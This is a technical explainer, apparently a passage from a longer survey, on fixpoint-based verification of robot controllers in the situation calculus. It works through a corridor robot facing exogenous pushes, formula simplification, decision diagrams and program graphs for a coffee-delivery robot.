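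The robot starts at position 3, which satisfies X2 but not X3, so a controller can guarantee that it survives two rounds but not three. With pushes of strength up to 2, every controller that starts there therefore fails under some series of pushes. The failed run of the obvious program had left open whether another controller could succeed.

### Getting back to the dock

Now let the goal be pos = 0, with at most one push(1) per action as in the first safety calculation. The reaching loop gives:

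```
X0  =  pos = 0
X1  =  pos = 0  ∨  Step(X0)   ≡   pos = 0 ∨ pos = 1
X2  =  pos = 0  ∨  Step(X1)   ≡   pos = 0 ∨ pos = 1
```

Position 1 joins in the first round, since one step back takes the robot into the dock and no push moves it from there. Position 2 does not join in the second round, because a push can return the robot to 2 after it steps back to 1. No other position joins either, so the loop ends. The robot is safe at every position from 0 to 5, but it can guarantee docking only from 0 and 1.

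The two answers differ because of one kind of run, in which the robot moves from position 4 to 3, someone pushes it back to 4, and this repeats forever. This run is safe because the robot never enters the stairwell, but it fails the docking goal, which requires the robot to reach the dock after a finite number of rounds. The robot has no better move, because it gains at most one place per round and a push can undo that gain. This result depends on people being able to keep pushing forever. A fairness assumption would rule that out and enlarge the set of positions from which docking is certain.

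With pushes of strength up to 2, docking is again guaranteed only from positions 0 and 1. Those are now also the only safe positions, so a robot that cannot reach the dock immediately cannot be sure of staying safe either.

### Why each loop finds the right set

The loops work because Step is monotone, meaning that if φ implies ψ, then Step(φ) implies Step(ψ). This is because if φ holds after an action whatever event comes next, then so does ψ. Monotonicity is also visible in the formula for Step, where φ never appears under a negation.

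Because the step is monotone, each approximant in the safety loop implies the one before it. X1 implies X0, since X1 is ¬Bad conjoined with another condition. Applying the step to both sides shows that X2 implies X1, then that X3 implies X2, and so on. In the reaching loop, each approximant implies the next, so the sets can only grow.

Each loop stops at a fixpoint. For safety, this is a solution of X ≡ ¬Bad ∧ Step(X), and for reaching the goal, it is a solution of X ≡ Goal ∨ Step(X). The Knaster–Tarski theorem on monotone operations guarantees that each equation has a greatest and a least solution among sets of states. An equation can have many solutions, as both do in the corridor. With pushes of strength 0 or 1, pos ≤ k solves the safety equation for every whole number k from 1 to 5, and so does False. The docking equation has infinitely many solutions, because pos ≤ k solves it for every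 k from 1 upwards.

The safe states are given by the greatest fixpoint. If a set contains no bad states, and in each of its states the robot has an action that keeps it in the set whatever event follows, then the robot can stay safe forever by choosing such an action each time. By the theorem, the greatest fixpoint is the union of all such sets, so it contains exactly the states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The least fixpoint is False here, which would make the whole corridor count as unsafe.

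The goal-reaching states are the least solution, which contains only the goal states and the states from which the robot can reach the goal step by step. The greatest solution of the docking equation is True, which holds at every position, because a robot that keeps moving forever without docking still satisfies "docked, or able to move to another state like this one" at each moment.

The safety loop stops at the greatest solution because it starts from above. Let Y be any solution of the safety equation. Y implies ¬Bad, which is X0. Applying the step to both sides turns Y into itself and X0 into X1, so Y implies X1 and, by the same argument, every later approximant. If the loop stops at Xn, then Xn is a solution and all other solutions imply it. The argument for the reaching loop is the same with the implications reversed.

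### From all futures to the initial state

The stopping test has to compare the two formulas in all states, because comparing them only at the robot's starting point can stop the loop too early. With pushes of strength up to 2, X0 and X1 are both true at position 3, so a test at that position would end the loop and report that the robot is safe, two rounds before the approximant that excludes position 3. De Giacomo and colleagues state the underlying proposition for "a situation S", which has to mean an arbitrary situation. Their procedure correctly tests whether the equivalence follows from the unique names axioms and the list of action types alone, with no information about the start. This is a first-order question, although for a numerical fluent like pos it also requires the facts of arithmetic.

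Their main theorem about the procedure can now be stated. Let Ψ be a property written with the one-move operator and with least and greatest fixpoints, such as "the robot can stay out of the stairwell for ever", and let τ(Ψ) be the formula that the procedure returns. If the procedure terminates, then

```
D ⊨ Ψ[S0]    if and only if    D0 ∪ Duna ⊨ τ(Ψ)[S0]
```

where Duna here includes the list of action types. On the left is a second-order question about all possible futures, for which a prover would need the full action theory and its induction axiom. On the right is a first-order question about the initial state. For the corridor robot with pushes of strength up to 1, the right-hand side asks whether pos(S0) = 3 implies pos(S0) ≤ 5. All the reasoning about endless series of pushes has already gone into computing the bound.

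The theorem applies only if the approximants settle, and according to the paper this is not guaranteed in general. They always settle when every fluent is a true-or-false property without arguments, because there are only finitely many different formulas.

The equivalence also holds when the initial description is incomplete. With 1 ≤ pos(S0) ≤ 3 and pushes of strength up to 1, the description implies pos(S0) ≤ 5, so the robot can stay safe from any position in the initial range. With pushes of strength up to 2, the description implies neither pos(S0) ≤ 1 nor its negation. The theory then proves neither that the robot can stay safe nor that it cannot, which is correct because the robot can stay safe from position 1 but not from positions 2 or 3.

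The paper's running example is noughts and crosses, where Ψ is "player X can force a win". Ψ does not follow from the empty board, but it does follow after X takes the centre and the opponent takes the middle square of the top row.

A property can also nest one fixpoint inside another. "The robot can stay forever in states from which it can guarantee docking" is a greatest fixpoint with the docking fixpoint inside it, and the procedure computes the inner one first. With pushes of strength 1, the inner result is {0, 1}, and the outer loop does not change it. De Giacomo and colleagues nest fixpoints this way for a scheduler that passes requests to two song-search services, one by author and one by title. The scheduler must always avoid errors and eventually get each request served, which puts a least fixpoint inside a greatest one.

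### Reading a controller off the result

A verifier that finds the safe set has nearly found a controller as well. Let X be the formula that the safety loop returns. In any state where X holds, the robot may take any possible action after which X still holds whatever event comes next. For pushes of strength up to 1, X is pos ≤ 5, and the conditions for the two actions are:

```
stay :   Every(X)                         ≡   pos ≤ 4
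back :   pos > 0  ∧  R[Every(X), back]    ≡   1 ≤ pos ≤ 5
```

At position 5 the robot must go back, in the dock it must stay, and anywhere between it can do either. The robot can therefore work in the corridor at any position up to 4 for any length of time, and must stop only when it is at 5. These conditions allow every safe controller, because any action they forbid lets some event take the robot out of X, and from there the environment can eventually force it down the stairs. With pushes of strength up to 2, the robot has no choice of action, since it must go back at position 1 and stay at position 0.

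For reaching a goal it isn't enough to keep inside the set. Suppose the corridor is empty, so that the only push is push(0), and the robot should dock without falling down the stairs on the way. The second condition needs a small change to the loop, because the axioms allow a robot at position 7 to climb back up and Reach(pos = 0) would accept that route. Each round now computes Goal ∨ (¬Bad ∧ Step(X)):

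```
X0 = {0}    X1 = {0, 1}    X2 = {0, 1, 2}    …    X5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}    X6 = X5
```

A robot that stays at position 3 remains in the final set but never docks. It needs an action that brings the goal closer, and the approximants measure how close the goal is. Each state's round number is the smallest i for which Xi holds there. From a state with round number i above 0, the robot picks an action after which Xi−1 holds whatever event follows. Such an action exists because a state joins in round i only if it has one. The round number falls with every action and cannot fall below 0, so the robot reaches the goal after at most i rounds. At position 3, the only suitable action is to go back, which lowers the round number from 3 to 2.

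So a safety controller needs only the last formula, while a controller that must reach a goal needs the whole series. De Giacomo and colleagues note in their discussion that a verifier storing the intermediate approximants can construct a strategy from them, provided the initial situation is completely known.

The proviso matters even in a corridor with two safe positions. Suppose pushes have strength up to 2 and the robot starts at position 0 or 1 without knowing which. The initial description implies pos(S0) ≤ 1, so the theorem implies that the robot can stay safe. But the right action at 1 is to go back, which is impossible at 0, and the right action at 0 is to stay, which at 1 could end with the robot at 3. The robot doesn't know which action to take because it doesn't know where it is. The paper calls the missing property epistemic feasibility, meaning that the robot has enough information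 to make the choices its strategy calls for. Here, a sensor that detects the dock would provide that information.

### Any number of pushes between two actions

The results so far allow one event per action. If any number of push(1) events can occur between two actions, the step becomes StepAny. Regression alone cannot compute StepAny because it quantifies over situations. Kelly and Pearce remove that quantifier by running a separate loop over the events.

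Their loop involves no choice by the robot at all. Let α describe the permitted actions, for instance "exogenous and possible". The persistence condition of φ under α is a formula P[φ, α] about the current state that holds exactly when φ holds now and after every finite series of permitted actions:

```
P[φ, α][s]   ≡   ∀s′ ( s ≤α s′  ⊃  φ[s′] )
```

Here s ≤α s′ means that s′ is s itself or follows from s by actions that each satisfy α at the moment they happen. This defines the formula without showing how to find it. To find it, Kelly and Pearce define persistence for one step and repeat it:

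```
P1[φ, α]  =  φ  ∧  ∀a ( α(a)  ⊃  R[φ, a] )

Persist(φ, α):
    X    := φ
    Xnew := P1[X, α]
    while Duna does not entail  X ⊃ Xnew:
        X    := Xnew
        Xnew := P1[X, α]
    return X
```

As before, ∀a stands for a conjunction over the action types. This is the safety loop without the robot's "some action", so φ must hold whichever permitted actions occur. The test only checks whether X implies Xnew, because X is a conjunct of Xnew and the converse always holds.

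Kelly and Pearce prove that the test succeeds in round n if and only if the formula of that round is equivalent to the persistence condition. If X implies Xnew, then no single permitted action can make X false, and by induction no finite series of permitted actions can. Since X implies φ, φ persists wherever X holds. Conversely, if φ persists in a state, it remains true after any n permitted actions there, so the formula of round n holds in that state. The theorem also means that if some round produces the persistence condition, the test for that round succeeds, so the loop does not need to continue. The loop can therefore fail only by not finishing, either because no round produces the condition or because a prover never completes one of the tests.

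*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus* (Kelly, 2008), the more detailed version, describes the result as the greatest fixpoint below φ. The 2007 paper orders formulas the other way round and calls it the least fixpoint greater than φ. The thesis also argues that a persistence condition always exists, because it treats the formulas, with equivalent ones counted as the same, as a complete lattice, a structure in which even an infinite conjunction has a formula as its limit. This is too strong, because an ordinary language has only countably many formulas, which form a Boolean algebra, and a complete Boolean algebra is either finite or uncountable. The set of states in which φ persists always exists, but there may be no finite formula that describes it. The correctness of the loop does not depend on this argument.

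For the corridor, let α permit any possible push of strength 0 or 1. The loop for pos ≤ 5 then gives

```
pos ≤ 5,   pos ≤ 4,   pos ≤ 3,   pos ≤ 2,   pos ≤ 1,   pos ≤ 0,   pos ≤ 0
```

and ends with the docked robot as the only one that is safe under any number of pushes. Since the result is an ordinary formula about one state, it can take the place of the quantifier over situations in StepAny:

```
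StepAny(φ)  =  ⋁A ∃x ( Poss(A(x))  ∧  R[ Persist(φ, α), A(x) ] )
```

The safety loop can now use StepAny in place of Step, running the inner loop to completion in every round. The first round finds the positions from which some action leaves the robot in the dock. The robot can stay at 0 or go back from 1, so X1 is pos ≤ 1. The second round gives pos ≤ 1 again, so only positions 0 and 1 are safe, whereas all six were safe with one push(1) per action. Position 1 is safe only because the robot moves first. If pushes can also come before its first action, applying Persist once more, to pos ≤ 1, leaves only the dock.

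The same loop answers other questions when α changes. If α permits every possible action, including the robot's own, and the loop returns φ unchanged, then φ is an invariant. The condition pos ≥ 0 passes this test immediately because pushes never lower the position and a step back is possible only from above 0. This is why the sets in the corridor can start at 0 even though the formulas include only pos ≤ 5. With ¬Goal for φ and the same α, the loop finds the states in which the goal is futile, meaning that no series of actions and events can bring it about. Docking from position 3 isn't guaranteed, but it isn't futile either, because there may be no pushes.

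Kelly also notes that φ persists under α exactly when φ stays true throughout every run of a program that repeatedly picks and performs a permitted action. When the permitted actions are the exogenous ones, this program is ConGolog's δexo.

Kelly's main intended use was reasoning about knowledge. An agent that cannot observe certain actions knows φ only if φ would remain true after any number of them. A corridor robot that cannot sense pushes and was last sure it was at position 3 still knows that it is at 3 or beyond, but it no longer knows that it is clear of the stairs. Kelly and Pearce (2015) develop this into an account of agents that reason about their own knowledge from their observations, without a full history of the world.

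All these loops replace one second-order proof with a series of first-order tests. Kelly and Pearce note that the resulting formula does not depend on the initial description, so an agent can compute it once and reuse it for many situations. They acknowledge that it may be exponentially longer than φ. In their experience, having fewer axioms more than makes up for this, but they report no measurements. The 2010 paper on game structures likewise calls its study "essentially theoretical" and asks for experiments. In the corridor example, the formulas stayed short only because each round ended by replacing the long output of regression with a simple bound.

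## How are the growing formulas simplified?

Regression replaces each mention of a fluent with the whole right-hand side of its successor state axiom, and Step does this for every pair of robot action and event. Without simplification, the formulas soon become too large for a theorem prover, even for the corridor.

### How fast the formulas grow

The right-hand side of the axiom for position contains pos five times, so regression through one action turns each mention of pos into five. Each round regresses the formula through a push and then through one of the robot's actions, so each mention becomes 25. Step contains one copy of the regressed formula for stay and another for back, which doubles the count to 50. The precondition of back and the condition ¬Bad each add one more mention, so a formula with N mentions of pos has 50N + 2 after one round.

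With pushes of strength up to 2, the safety loop needs five rounds before it can stop. It starts from pos ≤ 5, with a single mention, and the next five formulas have

```
52      2,602      130,102      6,505,102      325,255,102
```

mentions of pos. The last of these formulas is equivalent to pos ≤ 1.

Each round also adds quantifiers. Regressing pos ≤ 5 literally gives "for some k, the new position is k and k ≤ 5", and the axiom for the new position contains another quantifier, ∃d. Each of the two actions in a round therefore adds two quantifiers, and "every push" adds one more, so after five rounds the most deeply nested mentions of pos are inside 25 quantifiers.

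The formula grows faster in a theory with more actions. With three types of robot action and two types of event, Step contains six copies of the previous formula. That gives 7,776 copies after five rounds and about 60 million after ten, not counting any repetition inside the axioms.

*Symbolic Verification of GOLOG Programs with First-Order BDDs* (Claßen, 2018) identifies this growth as the major challenge in implementing the method. Claßen's first program did not simplify the formulas, and it failed on even the smallest test problems. It failed because the theorem prover could not decide, even in 24 hours, whether two long formulas were equivalent, not because it ran out of memory. Besides the formulas' length, their deeply nested quantifiers also had a strong effect. Two other provers also failed to finish.

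### Rules for shortening a formula

It helps to start with the equalities between actions, since the unique names axioms determine whether each one is true or false. This leaves one of the five mentions of pos after stay or back, and four of the five after a push. Each round then turns N mentions into 8N + 2, so the fifth formula has 42,130 mentions instead of 325 million.

The next simplification uses preconditions. A robot action whose precondition cannot hold drops out of the disjunction, and an impossible event drops out of the conjunction. For example, back requires pos > 0, so it drops out at position 0.

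The other rules deal with quantifiers, contradictions and redundant cases. All of them appear in a game called Light World, which Kmiec (2013), in *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics*, works through by hand. The game has an infinite row of lights, one for each whole number, negative ones included. Two players, X and O, take turns to flip one switch each, and X wins when lights 1 and 2 are both on. After a player flips switch t, light v is on if it was off and t = v, or if it was on and t ≠ v. The condition for X to win with a single flip is therefore:

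```
∃t (  ( (¬On(1) ∧ t = 1)  ∨  (On(1) ∧ t ≠ 1) )
    ∧ ( (¬On(2) ∧ t = 2)  ∨  (On(2) ∧ t ≠ 2) ) )
```

Multiplying this out gives four cases:

```
   ∃t ( ¬On(1) ∧ ¬On(2) ∧ t = 1 ∧ t = 2 )
∨  ∃t ( ¬On(1) ∧  On(2) ∧ t = 1 ∧ t ≠ 2 )
∨  ∃t (  On(1) ∧ ¬On(2) ∧ t ≠ 1 ∧ t = 2 )
∨  ∃t (  On(1) ∧  On(2) ∧ t ≠ 1 ∧ t ≠ 2 )
```

The top line is a contradiction, since t cannot be both 1 and 2, so it can be removed. On the second line, t must be 1, and substituting 1 for t removes the quantifier and leaves ¬On(1) ∧ On(2). The third line becomes On(1) ∧ ¬On(2) in the same way. The last line does not fix t, but a third switch exists, so On(1) ∧ On(2) remains. The disjunction of the three remaining cases is equivalent to On(1) ∨ On(2).

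The reaching loop also has to include the states where X has already won, meaning those where On(1) ∧ On(2) holds. On X's turn this adds nothing, because On(1) ∧ On(2) implies On(1) ∨ On(2), and a disjunct that implies another one is redundant. On O's turn, both lights would have to be on after every flip O could make, which is impossible because O can flip switch 1 or 3. So after one round of the loop, the states where X can guarantee a win are those where both lights are already on, or where it is X's turn and at least one of them is on. The next round gives the same formula, so the loop ends even though the row of lights is infinite. If lights 1 and 2 are both off at the start, X has no winning strategy.

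Multiplying out a formula doubles the number of cases for each additional condition with two alternatives, so a verifier should remove what it can first.

Some steps also need facts about numbers, such as merging "pos ≤ 3" with "pos > 0 and pos − 1 ≤ 3" to get pos ≤ 4 in the corridor. For this reason, Kmiec and Lespérance's *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics* adds axioms for the integers to the equivalence test. They note that their games need very little arithmetic, and that Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication, should be enough. The corridor also fits into Presburger arithmetic, which has an algorithm that eliminates quantifiers, so a program could find that "for every d from 0 to 2, pos + d ≤ 5" means pos ≤ 3.

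Other formulas can be simplified only with facts about the particular domain. In Oil Lamp World, another of Kmiec's games, a single player tries to light lamp 1, but can light a lamp only if its right-hand neighbour is already burning. The formula for winning grows from On(1) to On(1) ∨ On(2), then On(1) ∨ On(2) ∨ On(3), and so on, and no rule of logic shortens it. In this game, lamp 5 is burning at the start and lamps never go out. A verifier that can use this fact can reduce the formula to true once it includes On(5). However, the result then holds only for games in which lamp 5 is burning.

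Kmiec tried five games with infinitely many states. In two of them, the formulas converged using only unique names and arithmetic, while the other three needed facts about the initial situation. In Mark Up, a number game, the formulas grow for many rounds before they simplify. They collect cases of the form "the current number plus 105 is divisible by 10", with 108, 111 and so on up to 132 in place of 105. These ten numbers all end in different digits, so one of the cases is always true and the whole list simplifies to "true". Kmiec proves that the loop ends by step 88. His overall impression was that the formulas simplified well in every round and did not grow exponentially, but he based this on a handful of games that he designed himself and calculated by hand.

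### Checking candidates one at a time

A verifier can also divide the current approximant X into small descriptions of states, called candidates, and check each one separately. In the safety loop, every approximant implies the one before it, so the new approximant is equivalent to X ∧ Step(X). If X is a disjunction of candidates, the verifier can conjoin each candidate with Step(X) and simplify the resulting short formula.

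For the corridor with pushes of strength up to 2, the candidates are pos = 0 to pos = 5, and the condition for the first round is pos ≤ 4:

```
pos = 5  ∧  pos ≤ 4   ≡   False
pos = 4  ∧  pos ≤ 4   ≡   pos = 4
```

The verifier drops position 5 because the conjunction is false. It keeps position 4 because the conjunction is equivalent to the candidate. In the next round the condition is pos ≤ 3, so the verifier drops position 4 as well. The loop can stop when a round leaves every candidate unchanged, which here happens when only positions 0 and 1 remain.

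A candidate may also be too vague for either answer. Suppose there is a gate at the top of the stairs, no action opens or closes it, and while it is closed a push cannot take the robot past position 5. For positions up to 5, the condition for the first round is now pos ≤ 4 ∨ Closed. The candidate pos = 5 leaves the state of the gate open, so the conjunction gives

```
pos = 5  ∧  ( pos ≤ 4 ∨ Closed )   ≡   pos = 5 ∧ Closed
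```

This is neither false nor equivalent to pos = 5, so the verifier has to split the candidate into "position 5 with the gate closed", which it keeps, and "position 5 with the gate open", which it drops. In later rounds, it splits positions 4, 3 and 2 in the same way. The safe states are then positions 0 and 1 with the gate open or closed, and positions 2 to 5 with the gate closed.

The reaching loop works on the states that have not yet joined. Suppose the robot should reach the dock at pos = 0 and pushes have strength up to 1. All positions outside the dock can form a single candidate, pos ≥ 1, and the condition Step(pos = 0) is pos ≤ 1. Their conjunction is pos = 1, so that position joins and pos ≥ 2 remains a candidate. Because the loop starts from ranges like this, the verifier does not have to list infinitely many positions.

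Splitting can also cause growth, since ten true-or-false fluents allow 1,024 complete descriptions. It is therefore best to split a candidate only when a conjunction requires it. Beck and Lakemeyer face the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs with First-Order State-Abstraction*. Their programs learn from rewards which choices to make, and they group states with the same expected reward to reduce the number of states. Combining a grouping of n formulas with one of m formulas gives n × m conjunctions, many of them contradictory.

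The growth is worse when a program may choose an object, because a description then has to record, for each of n formulas about the object, whether some object satisfies it. This makes 2ⁿ combinations. Beck and Lakemeyer reduce this number by looking for a condition that does not depend on the object, such as "the robot is in the dock", and that each formula either includes or rules out. Combinations that would need the robot to be both in the dock and outside it can't occur, so they can be left out. With ten formulas, five for each case, this leaves 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 of the 1,024 combinations.

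### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a formula as a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. The formula A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), for example, becomes:

```
A?   yes →  true
     no  →  B?   yes →  true
                 no  →  false
```

If two parts of a diagram are identical, the program stores them once, and if both answers to a question lead to the same place, it removes the question. After these reductions, two equivalent formulas have the same diagram as long as the questions come in the same order. The diagram above is also the diagram of A ∨ B, so the repeated A has disappeared without a search for a suitable rule. Diagrams are often much smaller than written formulas, although a bad order of questions can prevent this. According to Claßen, they greatly increased the size of the problems that a verifier could handle for systems with finitely many states.

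These diagrams work for formulas without quantifiers. To use them in first-order logic, Claßen adapts a technique by Sanner and Boutilier, who push each quantifier as far inwards as it will go:

```
∃x ( φ(x) ∨ ψ(x) )       becomes   ∃x φ(x)  ∨  ∃x ψ(x)
∃x ( φ(x) ∧ ψ )          becomes   ∃x φ(x)  ∧  ψ
∃x ( x = y  ∧  φ(x) )    becomes   φ(y)
```

In the middle rule, ψ does not mention x. The last rule removed t in Light World. Similar rules apply to ∀, with "and" and "or" swapped. Sanner and Boutilier recommend starting with the innermost quantifier, but Claßen found that starting with the outermost worked better for verification. When no quantifier can move any further, the program treats each remaining quantified part as a single true-or-false variable.

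Claßen's example, with dishes in place of abstract predicates, is the formula

```
∃x ( Dirty(x)  ∨  ∀y ( Dirty(x) ∧ Cup(x) ∧ ¬Dirty(y) ) )
```

Pushing the quantifiers inwards gives "something is dirty, or there is a dirty cup and nothing is dirty". If A stands for "something is dirty" and B for "there is a dirty cup", the formula is A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which the diagram reduces to A ∨ B.

This is still longer than necessary, because if a cup is dirty, then something is dirty. The diagram doesn't show this redundancy because it represents A and B as unrelated questions. Claßen's program therefore turns the result back into a list of clauses and uses a theorem prover to check which parts imply others. Here the prover finds that B implies A, so only "something is dirty" is left.

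The same limitation affects the test that ends the loop. A and A ∨ B are equivalent in this example but have different diagrams, so comparing diagrams could fail to detect that the loop has finished. The program therefore has to call the theorem prover here too. The diagrams and rules help mainly by keeping the formulas passed to the prover short.

### Test problems and running times

Claßen tested the verifier with two household robots. One of them fetches coffee for people who can place a request at any time. The number of people has no limit, but the queue of waiting requests does. The verifier took these times, in seconds, to answer three questions about the program, with a limit of 300 seconds for each:

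| Places in the queue | Can the queue be empty after the first action? | Can it stay empty until the robot picks up a coffee? | Can it happen that no request is ever served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | over 300 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 | over 300 |

Only the last of the three questions is about a condition that holds forever, so it is the closest to the corridor's safety question. It is also the one that becomes impractical to answer as the queue grows from three places to five.

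The other robot collects dirty dishes from several rooms. With ten rooms and ten dishes, the verifier took 163 seconds to build a graph of the stages that the program can be in, compared with 0.02 seconds for one room and one dish. It then answered four questions about one particular cup in at most 1.1 seconds each, for example whether the cup can stay dirty forever in a particular room. It ran out of time on the question of whether there will eventually be a dirty dish anywhere.

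Claßen concedes that the examples look like toys but considers them fairly representative of what the group's own household robot could do. Both robots have quite simple theories and, unlike the corridor, neither needs arithmetic. The running times also don't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the quantifier rules and the prover, a combination Claßen calls ad hoc.

More importantly for a guarantee against exogenous events, Claßen's verifier can check only whether some run of the program has a property or whether all runs do. Like the relation Do, it cannot express that there is an action after which the property holds whichever event follows.

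Kmiec's verifier, written in the logic programming language Prolog, does have this alternation, but it avoids formula growth by checking one specific state instead of computing formulas for whole sets of states. It works out whether the first approximant is true in that state, then the next, and so on, until one is true or it reaches a preset number of rounds. Kmiec tested it on noughts and crosses. With X in a corner and O in the middle of the top row, the verifier found after 6 seconds that X can force a win. From the empty board, where X has no winning strategy, it took 15 minutes to reach the preset limit.

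Kmiec also tried two variations. In the first, he assumed that O always takes a free corner, and the verifier found in 4 seconds that X can force a win from the empty board under that assumption. In the second, he wrote the rules of the game as a program in GameGolog, a version of Golog that records which player makes each choice. This was more convenient to write but much slower to run, and the test that had taken 6 seconds took 36 minutes.

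Kmiec's verifier requires complete information about the state and a finite number of actions, and it never checks whether two consecutive approximants are equivalent. Noughts and crosses does not need that check because the board is full after nine moves, but the corridor does. With pushes of strength up to 1, every approximant of the safety loop is true at position 3, so a program that only evaluates them one by one would never establish that the robot is safe for ever. With pushes of strength up to 2, it would find a false approximant after three rounds and correctly report that the robot is not safe.

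Claßen's program works with formulas for whole sets of states but does not solve the game against the environment. Kmiec's program does, but only one state at a time. The corridor calculation requires solving the game with formulas for whole sets of states. Kmiec did such calculations by hand and lists automating them as future work.

Claßen's public code, *Vergo*, continues this line of work. It rearranges formulas in Prolog and uses a separate theorem prover, normally E, to answer logical questions. Claßen describes the algorithms as proofs of concept. *Vergo* now also includes code that constructs controllers, and its reference list includes a 2025 paper by Hofmann and Claßen on agent programs in nondeterministic environments. The construction code first reduces the problem to a finite set of abstract states, so it does not have to simplify a growing formula in every round. However, in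 the 2018 experiments, verification by finite abstraction was far slower than the fixpoint method, because the number of abstract states can grow doubly exponentially even when each action affects only the objects it names.

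## How is a control program that has already been written checked?

The loops so far describe where some controller could succeed, and a formula about the robot's position is enough for that. A robot that follows a program also has a place in the program, and the same position can be safe at one place and unsafe at another. Suppose the designer lets the corridor robot rest after every move:

```
while True do
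    if pos > 0 then back else stay endIf ;
    stay
endWhile
```

With pushes of strength up to 1, a robot at position 5 survives the next push if it is about to go back, but may not if it is about to rest. A verifier therefore needs a formula for each place. If both formulas start as pos ≤ 5, and each round regresses them through the program's next action and every push, the highest position they allow falls as follows:

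```
about to move    5  5  4  4  3  3  2  2  1  1  1
about to rest    5  4  4  3  3  2  2  1  1  0  0
```

The program is safe only if the robot starts at position 0 or 1. In each pass through the loop, the robot gains one place and can lose two, so enough pushes will send a robot that starts at position 3 down the stairs. A better controller could have kept the robot safe from any starting position up to 5.

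### A graph of the coffee robot's program

Claßen and Lakemeyer make this method systematic by turning the places in a program into the nodes of a graph. Their example is a version of the coffee robot from the 1997 workshop paper:

```
loop
    if ¬Empty(queue)
    then (πp) selectRequest(p) ; pickupCoffee ; bringCoffee(p)
    else wait
```

The theory has two fluents, HoldingCoffee and queue. At the start, the robot has no coffee and the queue is empty. The exogenous event requestCoffee(p), in which person p orders a coffee, can happen whenever the queue isn't full. The robot can select only the request at the front of the queue. It can pick up a coffee only if it isn't holding one, and it can bring a coffee only if it is holding one. The program runs concurrently with δexo, the process that performs exogenous actions.

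The state of such a system consists of the history so far and the program that remains to be executed. There are infinitely many histories but only a few remaining programs, which are the nodes of the characteristic graph. Each edge is an action with a guard, the condition under which the program allows that action.

The graph is built by following the structure of the program. A single action becomes two nodes, one before the action and one after, with an edge between them. In a sequence, the second part's graph begins where the first part's ends. A test becomes a guard on the next action instead of a separate edge, so no event can occur between the test and the action. A choice has a starting node with the outgoing edges of both branches. In a repetition, the edges that would reach the end of the body lead back to its start. Two concurrent programs have a node for each pair of positions,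 one in each program, and every edge advances one of the programs.

In the coffee robot's program, the three actions in the *then* branch form a chain, and the loop bends its end back to the start. The process δexo has only one place, so pairing it with the program adds no nodes, only an edge from each node to itself:

```
v0 :  the loop
v1 :  pickupCoffee ; bringCoffee(p) ; the loop
v2 :  bringCoffee(p) ; the loop

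v0 → v0    wait                         if Empty(queue)
v0 → v1    selectRequest(p), some p     if ¬Empty(queue)
v1 → v2    pickupCoffee
v2 → v0    bringCoffee(p)
v0 → v0,  v1 → v1,  v2 → v2             any exogenous action
```

The verifier also adds each action's precondition to its guard. Every node has a condition under which the program may stop there. This program runs forever, so that condition is always false.

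### Labelling the nodes

Consider the question of whether the robot might never select a request. Let ψ mean that the last action was not a selection. The verifier first labels every node with ψ. In each round it then keeps a label only where some edge leads to a state in which the label of the next node holds:

```
New(v)  =  Old(v)  ∧  ⋁ ∃x ( guard  ∧  Poss(t)  ∧  R[Old(v′), t] )
```

The disjunction covers all edges from v. For each edge, t is the action, x stands for any values to be chosen, and v′ is the node the edge leads to. This is the safety loop with one formula per node, except that it requires "some edge" for both the robot's actions and the environment's.

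Claßen and Lakemeyer work through the case of a queue with two places. If n is the number of waiting requests and H means that the robot is holding coffee, the labels develop as follows, with ψ as a further condition in every cell:

| Round | v0 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n ≤ 1 | n ≤ 1 or ¬H | n ≤ 1 or H |
| 2 | n = 0 | n = 0 or ¬H | n = 0, or n = 1 and H |
| 3 | n = 0 | n ≤ 1 and ¬H | n = 0 and H |
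| 4 | n = 0 | n = 0 and ¬H | n = 0 and H |
| 5 | n = 0 | n = 0 and ¬H | n = 0 and H |

At v0, the edge for selectRequest contributes nothing because ψ is false after a selection. A run can therefore continue from v0 only if another request arrives, which requires a free place in the queue, or the robot waits, which requires an empty queue. This gives n ≤ 1 in the first round. The second round excludes n = 1 because another request would fill the queue and leave selection as the only possible action. The labels stop changing in the fifth round.

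The robot starts at v0 with an empty queue and has not yet selected anything, so the label is true and the answer is yes. In the run in question, nobody orders coffee and the robot waits forever.

Infinitely many people might order, but the loop still ends because only the number of waiting requests matters, not who made them. A first-order formula can express "exactly one request is waiting" without naming anyone. A purely propositional method would have to list a fixed set of people instead, and Claßen and Lakemeyer point out that this makes the number of states grow exponentially.

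### Always, eventually and until

The procedure handles three basic kinds of property, each about some run of the program: φ holds after the next action, φ always holds, or φ holds until χ does. For "next", the verifier only needs to go one step back along the edges. For "until", as in the reaching loop, it starts with χ at every node and keeps adding the states where φ holds and some edge leads to a state already included. "Eventually φ" is the special case "true until φ".

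Negation turns these into properties of every run:

```
on every run, always φ       =   not ( on some run, eventually ¬φ )
on every run, eventually φ   =   not ( on some run, always ¬φ )
```

Properties can also be combined with "and", "not" and quantifiers. Let C[φ] be the formula that the procedure returns for a property φ. The soundness theorem is that, if the computation terminates, then

```
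D ⊨ φ    if and only if    D0 ∪ Duna ⊨ C[φ]
```

As with the theorem for the game procedure, the method reduces a question about infinite runs to a first-order question about the initial situation. The computation may not terminate, because checking whether the labels have changed is undecidable in general and the labels might keep changing forever.

The method does not cover one property that is important to the coffee robot's users: on every run, whenever someone makes a request, the robot eventually selects it. "Eventually" must refer here to the rest of the run already under way. In the restricted language, however, each temporal operator comes with its own program, which starts from its beginning, so an inner "eventually" would refer to a new run.

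Claßen and Lakemeyer state that the coffee robot still has this property. It does because the queue's size is limited, so new requests can delay the robot only until the queue is full, when the robot's next action is the only possible one. If the queue had no limit, requests could keep arriving forever and the robot might never act, so the property would need a fairness assumption.

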